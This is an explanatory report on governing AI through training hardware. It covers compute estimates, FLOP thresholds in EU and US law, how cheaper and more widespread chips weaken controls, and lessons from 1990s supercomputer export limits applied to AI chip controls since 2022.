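# Restricting AI training hardware when hardware is cheap and widespread: when treaty controls work, when chips must be sequestered, and when neither is enough

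## Training hardware and the case for controlling it

Compute governance is the use of computing hardware to regulate artificial intelligence. Governments can track who holds the hardware, limit who may buy it, or set rules for how its owners use it. Most proposals concern AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, which are processors built for AI work and sold mainly for data centers. Building the most capable AI models takes a great many of these chips, so a government that controls the chips can influence who builds the models. How much influence it has depends on the state of the hardware, which changes from year to year. A restriction that works while a few companies own all the suitable machines may fail once such machines are cheap and common.

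### What happens in a training run

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers. For a language model, the developer's software feeds in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network predicts each next token. The software then measures the error, works backward through the network to calculate how much each parameter contributed to it, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. A large run repeats this over trillions of tokens. After this stage, called pre-training, developers refine the model with further training on selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the parameters according to how well the model's answers score.

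The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it performs, measured in FLOP. Chip makers rate their products in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with the total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has traveled. In that comparison, the chip's rating is the car's speed.

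For most language models a short formula gives the total. The European Commission (2025) sets it out in its guidelines for AI developers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 arises because, for each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those P is the number used per token. The Commission's example is a small model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

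An inspector who knows nothing about the model can calculate the same total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) takes an H100's peak as 990 trillion FLOP per second and assumes that a training run achieves 30% of it. At that rate, one H100 would need eight years to train the Commission's small model, and a hundred would need a month. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which California's AI law begins to apply, would take one H100 more than 10,000 years. A developer would need about 43,000 H100s to finish it in 90 days.

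### Many chips to train a model, few to run it

Those 43,000 chips all adjust one set of parameters and must pool their results before each adjustment, so the links between chips matter nearly as much as the chips. A cluster is a group of chips linked closely enough to train one model together. Developers usually put a cluster in one data center because communication over long distances slows the work. Distributed training, which trains one model across several sites, is possible and could weaken this constraint. Clusters also need a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a 20,000-chip H100 cluster announced by Amazon's cloud division would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling.

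Running a trained model is called inference. The parameters no longer change, so each copy of the model can work alone. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy of a frontier model needs "perhaps only a few dozen chips". Companies use more compute for inference than for training overall because they serve millions of people at once, but someone who has obtained the weights and wants one working copy can manage with about a thousandth of the hardware used to train the model. Modifying a finished model can take even less hardware. Researchers used $200 and a single graphics processor to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published.

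A restriction on hardware is therefore most effective before a model exists. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons for regulating development as well as use. The first is that nobody can reliably find every computer running a copy of a model. The second is that some harms do not depend on the scale of use. If a model can design a new pathogen, one copy is enough. For a dangerous model, meaning one that could cause catastrophic harm or help someone else cause it, controlling chips may not help much after training.

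### Why chips and not data, algorithms or people

Developers need compute, data and algorithms, and skilled people to combine them. The first reason to control compute is that training a frontier model, one about as capable as the best of its time, uses so much of it. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Developers kept paying for more because a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as compute rises. Compute predicts a model's practical abilities less reliably, and some abilities have appeared abruptly.

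That establishes that compute matters. Whether anyone can control it is a separate question, and here Sastry and colleagues point to four properties.

Large-scale training is *detectable* because it takes thousands of chips in buildings with conspicuous power and cooling. But a state could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and a satellite image does not show what a data center's computers are doing. Most large data centers do no AI training, and operators' records help identify the ones that do. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues note in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer paper, that an inference cluster needs constant internet traffic to serve its customers, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site.

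Chips are also *excludable*, because whoever physically holds a chip can cut off everyone else by unplugging it, and two users cannot use the same processing time. Chips are *quantifiable* too, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth.

The fourth property is a *concentrated supply chain*. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-center graphics processors. Controls on AI chips would also barely affect ordinary computing, because the same paper estimates that fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022 were high-end AI chips for data centers.

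Sastry and colleagues rate the alternatives on the same four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These judgments come from a group of experts, several of whom worked at OpenAI, and Heim and colleagues themselves call suspicion about that connection healthy. Still, the main contrast between hardware and information is hard to dispute. Data, algorithms and model weights are information, and copying them costs almost nothing. In the 1970s the US government tried to keep the RSA encryption algorithm out of circulation and failed. The scores for trained models are more open to question, since few companies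 make frontier models and those companies can guard the weights. But a single theft or public release of the weights ends that control permanently, whereas smuggling a chip gives the smuggler only one more chip.

### Three conditions

The same paper is specific about when control of compute works well. Other things being equal, it is more effective when:

1. reaching a given level of capability takes a large amount of compute;
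2. each unit of compute is expensive;
3. using a large amount of compute requires a large data center.

Sastry and colleagues say that all three are weakening. Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for a given result, a dollar buys more operations every year, and better methods of distributed training could let developers use several small sites instead of one large one.

How much this matters depends on what a government is trying to prevent. If it wants to oversee whoever has the most capable models, rising efficiency is a limited problem, because the leaders can use the same efficiencies and will still need the biggest clusters, at least while more compute keeps improving models. But if it wants to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability, every gain in efficiency lets more people reach that level. Proposals to stop the training of dangerous models usually have this second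 goal, so the erosion of the three conditions is a much more serious problem for them.

### What a government can restrict

A hardware restriction can apply at any point between the factory and the training run.

- **Production.** States can limit the making of AI chips or of the machines that make them. At the extreme they could close chip factories, and inspectors could check on a closure by monitoring electricity use, an idea that Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, mentions in a survey of such mechanisms.
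- **Export.** A state can forbid the sale of chips to particular countries or buyers, as the United States has done toward China since October 2022. It also restricts chipmaking equipment.
- **Possession.** An international registry could record who holds each AI chip, and a stricter rule could require owners to hold a license or give the chips up. A US executive order of 2023 required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s at peak speed.
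- **Cluster size.** Manufacturers could build chips that communicate at full speed only with a limited set of approved partners. Buyers could then own many chips without being able to join them into one large cluster. Heim and colleagues noted that no such chips existed when they wrote.
- **Use.** Regulators could license large training runs, or require cloud companies, which rent out chips by the hour, to identify their customers and report big jobs. Some designs put the rule into the chip itself, which would stop working when its license expired or would start a large job only with digital signatures from several parties.

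Ansari finds that, in general, the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. He classes the use of cloud companies' billing records as deployable now, but tamper-resistant counters on the chip that tally FLOP still need research. One estimate he cites is that the counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would then take four more years before enough chips in use contain them. This delay matters because every chip sold in the meantime lacks a counter.

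### Training thresholds now in law

The most legislatures have done so far is set a training threshold, a number of FLOP above which a developer takes on legal duties. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the Act as amended to July 2026. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, and may argue that its model is an exception. If the argument fails, the developer must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

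California's law, SB 53, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The definition quoted on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, with additional requirements for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The department must recommend each year whether to change the definition, starting no later than January 1, 2027. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on that date and uses the same figure in the text published by the New York State Senate. There is no federal equivalent. The 2023 executive order also had a 10^26 reporting threshold, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

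None of these laws caps the size of a training run or the number of chips anyone may own. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends thresholds used this way, as a filter that picks out models for closer examination, because compute is only a rough indicator of danger. A cap would rely far more heavily on that indicator. One published treaty proposal would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European figure, which would give developers strong reasons to understate their totals. Existing law is poorly prepared for that. Ansari observes that the American and European rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. The counting rules also have gaps. The European Commission's guidelines let a developer who trains a new model on the outputs of a larger one, a process called distillation, leave out the compute that trained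 the larger model.

### Two questions about the hardware

Whether any of these restrictions would hold depends on the price and distribution of hardware sufficient for the training run that a government wants to prevent. If that hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in a few dozen buildings, inspectors can visit them all, but if a mid-sized company can afford it, inspectors have to find thousands of owners, many of whom don't want to be found.

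Limits on production and export can keep new training hardware from being built, but they come too late for chips already sold. Someone has to locate those chips and either watch them or take them away.

The two main responses divide along that line. Treaty controls are limits on making, holding or using training hardware that states agree on and verify in one another. Sequestration, as used here, means taking a needed input, either chips or knowledge of training methods, out of general circulation and keeping it in a few guarded places. The literature has no settled definition of the term. The two responses overlap when a treaty requires states to move their AI chips into declared and monitored data centers, a measure known as chip consolidation.

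## What it means for hardware to be cheap and ubiquitous

People who call AI hardware "cheap and ubiquitous" may mean that computation costs little, that many people hold the machines, that a few machines are enough to train a model worth worrying about, or that the machines are easy to hide. Each property weakens a different kind of control. Low prices undermine any rule that relies on expense to keep most people out, and a registry is hard to run when many people hold the machines. If a small cluster is enough, a limit on cluster size has to be very strict, and inspectors can't check a machine they can't find. The four properties often occur together, but any one can hold without the others.

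### Four separate properties

The price that matters for a training run is the price per operation, which can fall even as chips become more expensive. Nvidia's best AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI. The newer chip performed 17 times as much computation per dollar. Yet a handful of companies bought most of the chips sold since then, so cheaper computation did not by itself make the hardware widespread.

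A holder here is anyone who physically controls a machine, which excludes people who only rent time on it. Billions of people hold laptops and phones, but most of these devices are poor value for training because their processors deliver less AI computation per dollar than AI chips do and only slow links connect them.

The minimum useful amount is the smallest linked group of chips that can train the model in question within a tolerable time. It depends on the model and on training methods as much as on the chip. A hundred H100s could train the European Commission's small example model in a month. That is a tiny cluster by current standards, but the chips alone would cost $2.6 million at the 2025 price of $26,000 each that Epoch AI uses. The minimum can therefore be small even when chips are expensive and few people or organizations have them.

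How easily hardware can be hidden depends on its size, power use, heat and paperwork. A state can hide tens of thousands of chips by building a data center inside a mountain, even if the project costs billions. But a cheap machine may be easy to find if the seller records every buyer.

### Four machines compared

The table compares four kinds of hardware that an ordinary company or a well-off individual could get. Computing speeds are theoretical peaks for 16-bit arithmetic, in trillions of FLOP per second, and link speeds are in gigabytes (GB) per second in each direction.

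| Machine | Price | Speed | Memory | Link speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming card (Nvidia RTX 5090) | $1,999 at launch in 2025 | 210 | 32 GB | 64 within a computer |
| AI desktop (Nvidia DGX Spark) | $3,999 at launch in 2025 | About 125 | 128 GB | 25 between machines |
| Older server (eight Nvidia A100s) | About $100,000 for the chips when new | 2,500 | 640 GB | 300 between its chips |
| Rented H100 | Roughly $2 to $4 an hour in 2025 | 990 | 80 GB | 450 within a server, 50 between servers |

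At its launch price, the gaming card offers almost three times as much speed per dollar as an H100. Gamers around the world own such cards, and one fits in an ordinary desktop computer and draws about 575 watts, so it is also easy to hide. However, it takes many of these cards to be useful for large models, mostly because each has limited memory.

Training takes much more memory than running a finished model. For every parameter, the software stores the current value, the latest correction and running averages that smooth later corrections. In a common setup this adds up to 16 bytes per parameter, so a 32 GB gaming card can hold about 2 billion parameters in training, before counting intermediate results. A model with a trillion parameters, the size of some leading open models, would need 16 terabytes for these values alone, which would fill 500 such cards. A developer can use fewer cards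 by moving some of this data to slower memory, but training then takes longer.

Those cards would also have to exchange their results. If two cards each train a copy of a 2-billion-parameter model, each must send roughly 4 GB of corrections per adjustment. That takes about a sixteenth of a second inside one computer but 32 seconds over a gigabit internet connection, and a run may need hundreds of thousands of adjustments. Developers can reduce the delay by compressing the corrections or sending them less often. But Nvidia dropped its fast chip-to-chip connector from new gaming cards in 2022, which makes them much harder to combine than data-center chips.

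The AI desktop has four times the gaming card's memory and a proper network port, but it is slower than the card and delivers slightly less speed per dollar than an H100. It can train or modify a model with several billion parameters while using less power than a gaming computer. It is also easy to hide and could become common. It is no better than the gaming card for frontier training, because holding a trillion-parameter model would take 125 desktops, connected by slower links than those inside a data-center server.

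Used servers are the hardest case to judge, because their price depends on when their owners sell. Epoch AI's figures imply that a new A100 cost about $12,600 in 2025 dollars. A used one matches a new H100 on speed per dollar only if it sells for less than about $8,200. It also costs more to run than newer chips, since Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt. A used server's advantage is that its eight chips are already connected by fast links and can together train a model of about 40 billion parameters. The server draws 6.5 kilowatts, about as much as a home electric car charger, so a small business could run one unnoticed. A few dozen would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

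Many more used servers may be on the way. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a given leading chip typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release. The H100 came out in 2022 and has now reached that age. About 4 million H100s and closely related H200s were sold from 2023 to 2025, a figure obtained by dividing Epoch AI's spending estimates by its prices. Their owners may keep them for inference, as many older chips are used now. If the owners sell them instead, hardware that was once in a few large data centers could end up with thousands of small buyers.

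Cloud computing lets people use chips without owning them. Anyone with a credit card can rent an H100, and a company with enough money can rent thousands that are already linked. At $3 an hour per chip, the 10^26 FLOP run described earlier, on 43,000 H100s for 90 days, would cost about $280 million, against $1.1 billion to buy the chips. Renting is cheaper for one run but not over the life of a chip, since the rent exceeds the purchase price after about a year.

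Even leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent a whole data center with the computing speed of about 300,000 H100 chips, plus part of another, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A few companies therefore hold the cloud hardware that many customers use. A customer may disguise its identity or purpose, but the operator knows where the machines are, how many the customer is using and how to turn them off. This is less true of online marketplaces that rent out gaming cards from people's homes, where the hardware also has many holders.

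### Could ordinary processors take over?

All four machines use chips suited to AI. If ordinary computer processors (CPUs) could do the job, the relevant hardware would include almost every office computer and web server in the world. That seemed more plausible in 2022 than it does now.

In 2019, Anshumali Shrivastava's group at Rice University presented SLIDE, a program that trains neural networks without calculating every unit. In many networks, most units output zero for any given input, but standard software calculates them all anyway. SLIDE sorts units into lookup tables according to their weights, then uses the tables to find and calculate only the units likely to be active for each input. Such lookups suit a CPU, whereas AI chips get their speed from doing the same arithmetic on large blocks of numbers. On a product-recommendation task with 670,000 possible answers, SLIDE on a 44-core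 CPU trained 3.5 times faster than conventional software on Nvidia's V100, then a standard AI chip. In 2021, the group worked with Intel to raise the advantage to as much as seven times.

This was a problem for compute governance because controls aimed at Nvidia's chips would miss ordinary processors, which have a huge second-hand market. Governments would also have to consider existing supercomputers, some of which run entirely on CPUs. But even in 2022, people who took the argument seriously doubted that it would hold. The CPU system was no cheaper than the chip it beat, and the test was unusually favorable because a network with 670,000 possible answers has many calculations to skip. Nobody had shown that the method worked for very large models on thousands of machines.

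SLIDE did not displace AI chips. ThirdAI, a company that Shrivastava co-founded, trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on CPUs, but Epoch AI reports that specialized chips power every frontier AI product. One reason is that those chips kept improving. The H100's peak speed is eight times the V100's, which is more than SLIDE's largest advantage. Skipping unnecessary calculation caught on in models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, but their designers group the parameters into large blocks, which AI chips handle well. A new method could still favor ordinary processors, but the 2019 result is weak evidence that one will.

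### How fast prices are falling

Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Improvement was close to zero until mid-2024, then very fast as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Since the early 2010s, the doubling time has been about 2.5 years.

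These figures use peak speeds from specification sheets, which can differ considerably from real performance. For Google and Amazon chips, they use what the companies pay to have the chips made, which is probably less than an outside customer would pay. The chip prices also exclude servers, networking and buildings. Still, computing power is clearly getting cheaper. If the 49% rate held for five years, the $1.1 billion of chips in the example above would cost about $150 million.

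Training a frontier model gets more expensive every year, even though a run of fixed size gets cheaper, because developers use the savings to train larger models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in compute for training frontier language models at a factor of five a year since 2020, and the growth in training costs at a factor of 3.5 a year.

Prices can also rise temporarily. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly cost of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year, as Anthropic and OpenAI competed for capacity. A shortage of memory chips, which are used in AI chips, game consoles and phones, had already raised consumer hardware prices in 2025. Such shortages may affect small buyers most, since they don't sign contracts years in advance.

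### Who holds the world's AI chips

By the end of 2025 chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI hardware, and the total had tripled within a year. Because installation takes time, Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were in operation. The sales total covers dedicated AI chips from the largest designers, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, and does not subtract retired chips. It converts different chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds for 8-bit arithmetic, so it is a poor guide to how well they work together.

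Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of that hardware at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter, mostly in TPUs, chips it designs itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

Counting compute by location gives a somewhat different result. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to a summary of customs and production data in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Location may be the more useful measure for a treaty, since inspectors need permission from the country where the chips are, whoever owns them.

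Epoch AI estimates that the largest data center held 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. By November 2026, the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had reached 1.5 million.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) says that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, and argues that this concentration would make tracking much easier. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to advanced AI development. There is less public evidence about where the chips are than about who owns them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the large data centers its researchers have located account for only a minority of the estimated world total. The rest may also be in large data centers, but nobody outside the industry has published a full map.

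### A smaller share of a larger stock

Even when the largest owners hold a rising share of hardware, the amount held by everyone else can grow. If T is the total stock and s is the largest owners' share, everyone else holds (1 − s) × T. That amount rises whenever the total grows faster than everyone else's share shrinks.

*The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026), a business newsletter, gives totals of 2.5 million H100-equivalents for early 2024 and 21.3 million for the end of 2025. The later total is close to Epoch AI's rounded figure. Combining both totals with Epoch AI's ownership shares gives a rough picture of the change.

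| | Early 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total (million H100-equivalents) | 2.5 | 21.3 |
| Share of the five largest owners | 63% | 71% |
| Share of everyone else | 37% | 29% |
| Amount held by everyone else (million) | 0.9 | 6.2 |

The outside share fell by about a fifth while the outside amount grew nearly sevenfold. With the total tripling in a year, the outside share would have to drop from 29% to below 10% in that time to keep the outside amount level. The total is still growing quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, nearly as much as the whole tracked stock at the start of 2024.

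For a government trying to prevent all training above a fixed size, the absolute amount of hardware matters more than its share of the total. Barnett argues that even if most hardware is easy to monitor, the untracked remainder could be large enough for a dangerous run. Six million H100-equivalents is about 140 times the 43,000 needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP.

Large owners, however, probably hold most of that six million. Chinese companies have over a million H100-equivalents and SpaceXAI has about 600,000. The remaining 4.5 million or so are spread among large cloud companies such as CoreWeave, universities, governments and small firms. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the smaller owners, so 4.5 million is only an upper limit on what they hold in dedicated AI chips, and the true figure could be much lower.

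This count leaves out gaming cards. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of desktop graphics cards a year, most of them far weaker than an RTX 5090. The RTX 4060, a popular budget model, has about 3% of an H100's peak speed. A hundred million such cards would amount to 3 million H100-equivalents, but each has only 8 GB of memory, and most could be connected to the others only through a home internet connection.

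## Export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s and on AI chips since 2022

The United States has twice limited exports of fast computing hardware to keep it from rivals: supercomputers from the Cold War into the 2000s, and AI chips since October 2022. The supercomputer controls are a useful comparison because cheap, widely sold hardware overtook them, and because researchers at Stanford University developed a test of whether such controls can work.

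### The supercomputer limits

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, a committee to coordinate restrictions on exports to the Eastern Bloc. Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer sold to a communist country needed government approval. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) judged in *Building on the Basics*, a study for the US government, that the policy had worked better than anyone could reasonably have expected. They knew of few cases in which a hostile country had covertly obtained and used a Western supercomputer.

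The United States first loosened its export controls on computers in January 1985. Manufacturers around the world were selling millions of personal computers through many dealers, so the Commerce Department stopped controlling models such as the IBM PC-XT and concentrated on the fastest machines. Japan had also begun to make supercomputers, and in 1984 it agreed with the United States to restrict exports jointly. Some buyers had to accept safeguards, such as 24-hour surveillance of the machine, audits of its activity records or limits on who could use it.

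The two governments first named about ten machines to control. In 1991 they switched to a speed limit of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Officials calculated a computer's MTOPS from its specifications, mainly its processors' speed and the length of the numbers they handled. The limit applied to each machine separately.

The table shows how it rose. The figures up to August 2000 come from Goodman and colleagues and from *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for Congress.

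| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China (2,000 for military buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in those countries |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in those countries |
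| Early 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in those countries |

For civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China, the export limit on computer performance rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. The last increase came after the Bush administration told Congress that computers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would soon be widely available, IT World Canada reported. Today an RTX 5090 gaming card performs over a thousand times as many operations per second as the 2002 limit allowed, though at lower numerical precision.

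### When a limit can work

Goodman and colleagues started from three conditions for export controls on computers: important military uses must require fast computers, hostile countries must have the skill to pursue those uses, and the computers must have features that make control possible. Controls have no purpose unless the first two conditions hold, and they can't work without the third.

From these conditions they derived a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound, L, is the speed of the best computer that a hostile country can get whatever the rules say. The country may make the machine itself, or so many may be on sale that nobody can track them. The upper bound, U, is the lowest speed that any feared use above L requires. A limit T can work only if

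L ≤ T < U

If officials set the limit below L, they spend effort on machines that will get through anyway. If they set it at U or higher, they let through a machine that is good enough for the feared use. Once L exceeds the requirements of all the feared uses, no workable limit remains.

How fast a computer an application requires often depends on how soon the answer is needed. If a decoded message is worthless after a day, the codebreaker needs a computer that can finish within 24 hours. The test uses this minimum and ignores any faster machine the US military owns. Engineers designing the F-22 fighter moved to faster computers over the years, but a hostile country could do the same calculations on a machine much slower than a supercomputer.

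In mid-1995, Goodman and colleagues estimated L at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found a group of weapons research uses that started at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of military operations, including battlefield surveillance and detailed weather forecasting, that started at about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 therefore passed the test at the time, but they expected L to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They also expected the requirements of existing uses to tend to fall as algorithms improved. New, more demanding uses could reopen the gap, but the researchers suspected that most military uses either were already possible on uncontrollable computers or would be by 2000.

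They had about three months for the study and gave little attention to clusters of ordinary computers. But they warned that control could fail if the industry turned from powerful individual machines to "basically uncontrollable building blocks" that buyers could combine.

Three years later, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) found in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* that the controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". They had trouble identifying extremely important uses that hostile countries would probably pursue and that a realistic limit would severely delay. When the Bureau of Export Administration released the study, it noted that buyers could already get new and used machines by mail order and through dealers.

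### Two complaints from the auditors

Congress's auditors first objected that the government had given up on controlling computers too easily. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) criticized the 1995 study for calling machines uncontrollable without evidence. The study treated uncontrollability as a balance between how hard computers are to track and how much government and industry are willing to pay to track them, but it did not estimate the cost. It also gave only a vague threshold for when tracking becomes difficult, somewhere between 200 and several thousand units.

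The auditors found that countries such as Russia and China could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. American companies dominated the market, and the Japanese, German and British governments had similar controls. After the 1996 change, US export licenses for computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid $8.5 million for illegally exporting 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. US officials were supposed to visit exported machines, but some governments, including China's, refused. A visit could also confirm only where a computer was, not what its owner did with it.

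By December 2000, critics said the system could not work as designed. GAO reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit then in force, from readily available parts. Each computer in such a cluster could be far below the limit. Los Alamos National Laboratory told the auditors that people in China and India knew how to build clusters, although running one was harder and took a lot of manual work. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said in an analysis that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". The Commerce Department's advisers had looked at three replacements for MTOPS, but none solved the problem.

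The White House was by then setting limits according to what manufacturers expected to sell within six months. It chose 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 because an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 was due early the next year. GAO complained that the White House had not assessed how this would affect national security. The 1998 study listed 172 military applications that had run on computers up to the new limit, and the president's report discussed only 22. The larger number overstates what the new limit made available, since many of those applications could have run on slower machines. Still, officials can use an estimate of L to identify which machines they can no longer control, but they also need to know what their rivals can do with them.

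The controls could be useful without being airtight because, as Goodman and colleagues noted, the United States also gains when a rival has to spend more money, effort and time to get the same technology. Imposing these burdens is a more modest aim than denial, and easier to defend for AI chips.

### From supercomputers to AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, began restricting AI chip exports to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. BIS wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it aimed to further restrict China's access to technology for modernizing its military. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have also needed a license for chips they receive in other countries, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

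The supercomputer limit of the 1990s only went up, but the government has both tightened and loosened its AI chip rules. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for AI chips worldwide. The Trump administration never enforced it. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China with case-by-case review. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory. Ten months later the government tightened the rules again.

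The size of the hardware gap is the best evidence that the controls have had an effect. Chinese companies' recorded share of the world's AI computing power was about 5% at the end of 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity for such sites but is short of chips. Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient.

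Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls. The Chinese government has tried to build up its own chip industry by doing without American chips, according to *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy. Some of the shortfall in purchases may therefore be Beijing's choice. But Huawei's limited production makes it hard to believe that Chinese companies would have bought so few of Nvidia's best chips in an open market.

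### How hardware still reaches Chinese developers

Some restricted chips get into China anyway. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimates the amount at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of Nvidia chips, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the power use that Sastry and colleagues calculated for an H100 cluster, this is about 1.2 million H100s. The conversion is rough because cooling and networking would reduce the number of chips, and newer models would do more computation with the same power. If the estimate is roughly right, diverted chips add about as much computing power as Epoch AI found in Chinese companies' recorded holdings at the end of 2025.

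Estimates of smuggling are uncertain because the people with the best information have reason to hide it. The evidence that enforcement was weak is better. According to reports cited by Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department delayed action for months against Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers. On November 23, 2026, the department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its list of restricted buyers.

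Chinese developers also rented restricted chips in foreign data centers. Before November 2026, this often got around the export rules because the chips never entered China and the renters never owned them.

Chinese companies have kept producing strong models with the hardware they have. Their best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are only some months behind the leading American models. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two US House committees named Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies using Chinese models. Huawei's chips are also in commercial use. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in December 2026 that the Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for one of its models. Serving users is inference rather than training, so this is weaker evidence that Huawei can replace Nvidia for the largest training runs.

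These facts count against any claim that the controls have cut China off from advanced AI, but the controls may still have slowed it down. A developer that trains a good model on scarce, smuggled or rented chips might have trained a better one, or served more customers, with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, mainly targets the rental loophole. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center, in any country, that supplies a significant volume of compute to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

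The rule also covers chips that were exported earlier. If a data center later starts selling large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a license. Those already selling it have 90 days to get one. BIS exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use because it considers them a smaller security threat.

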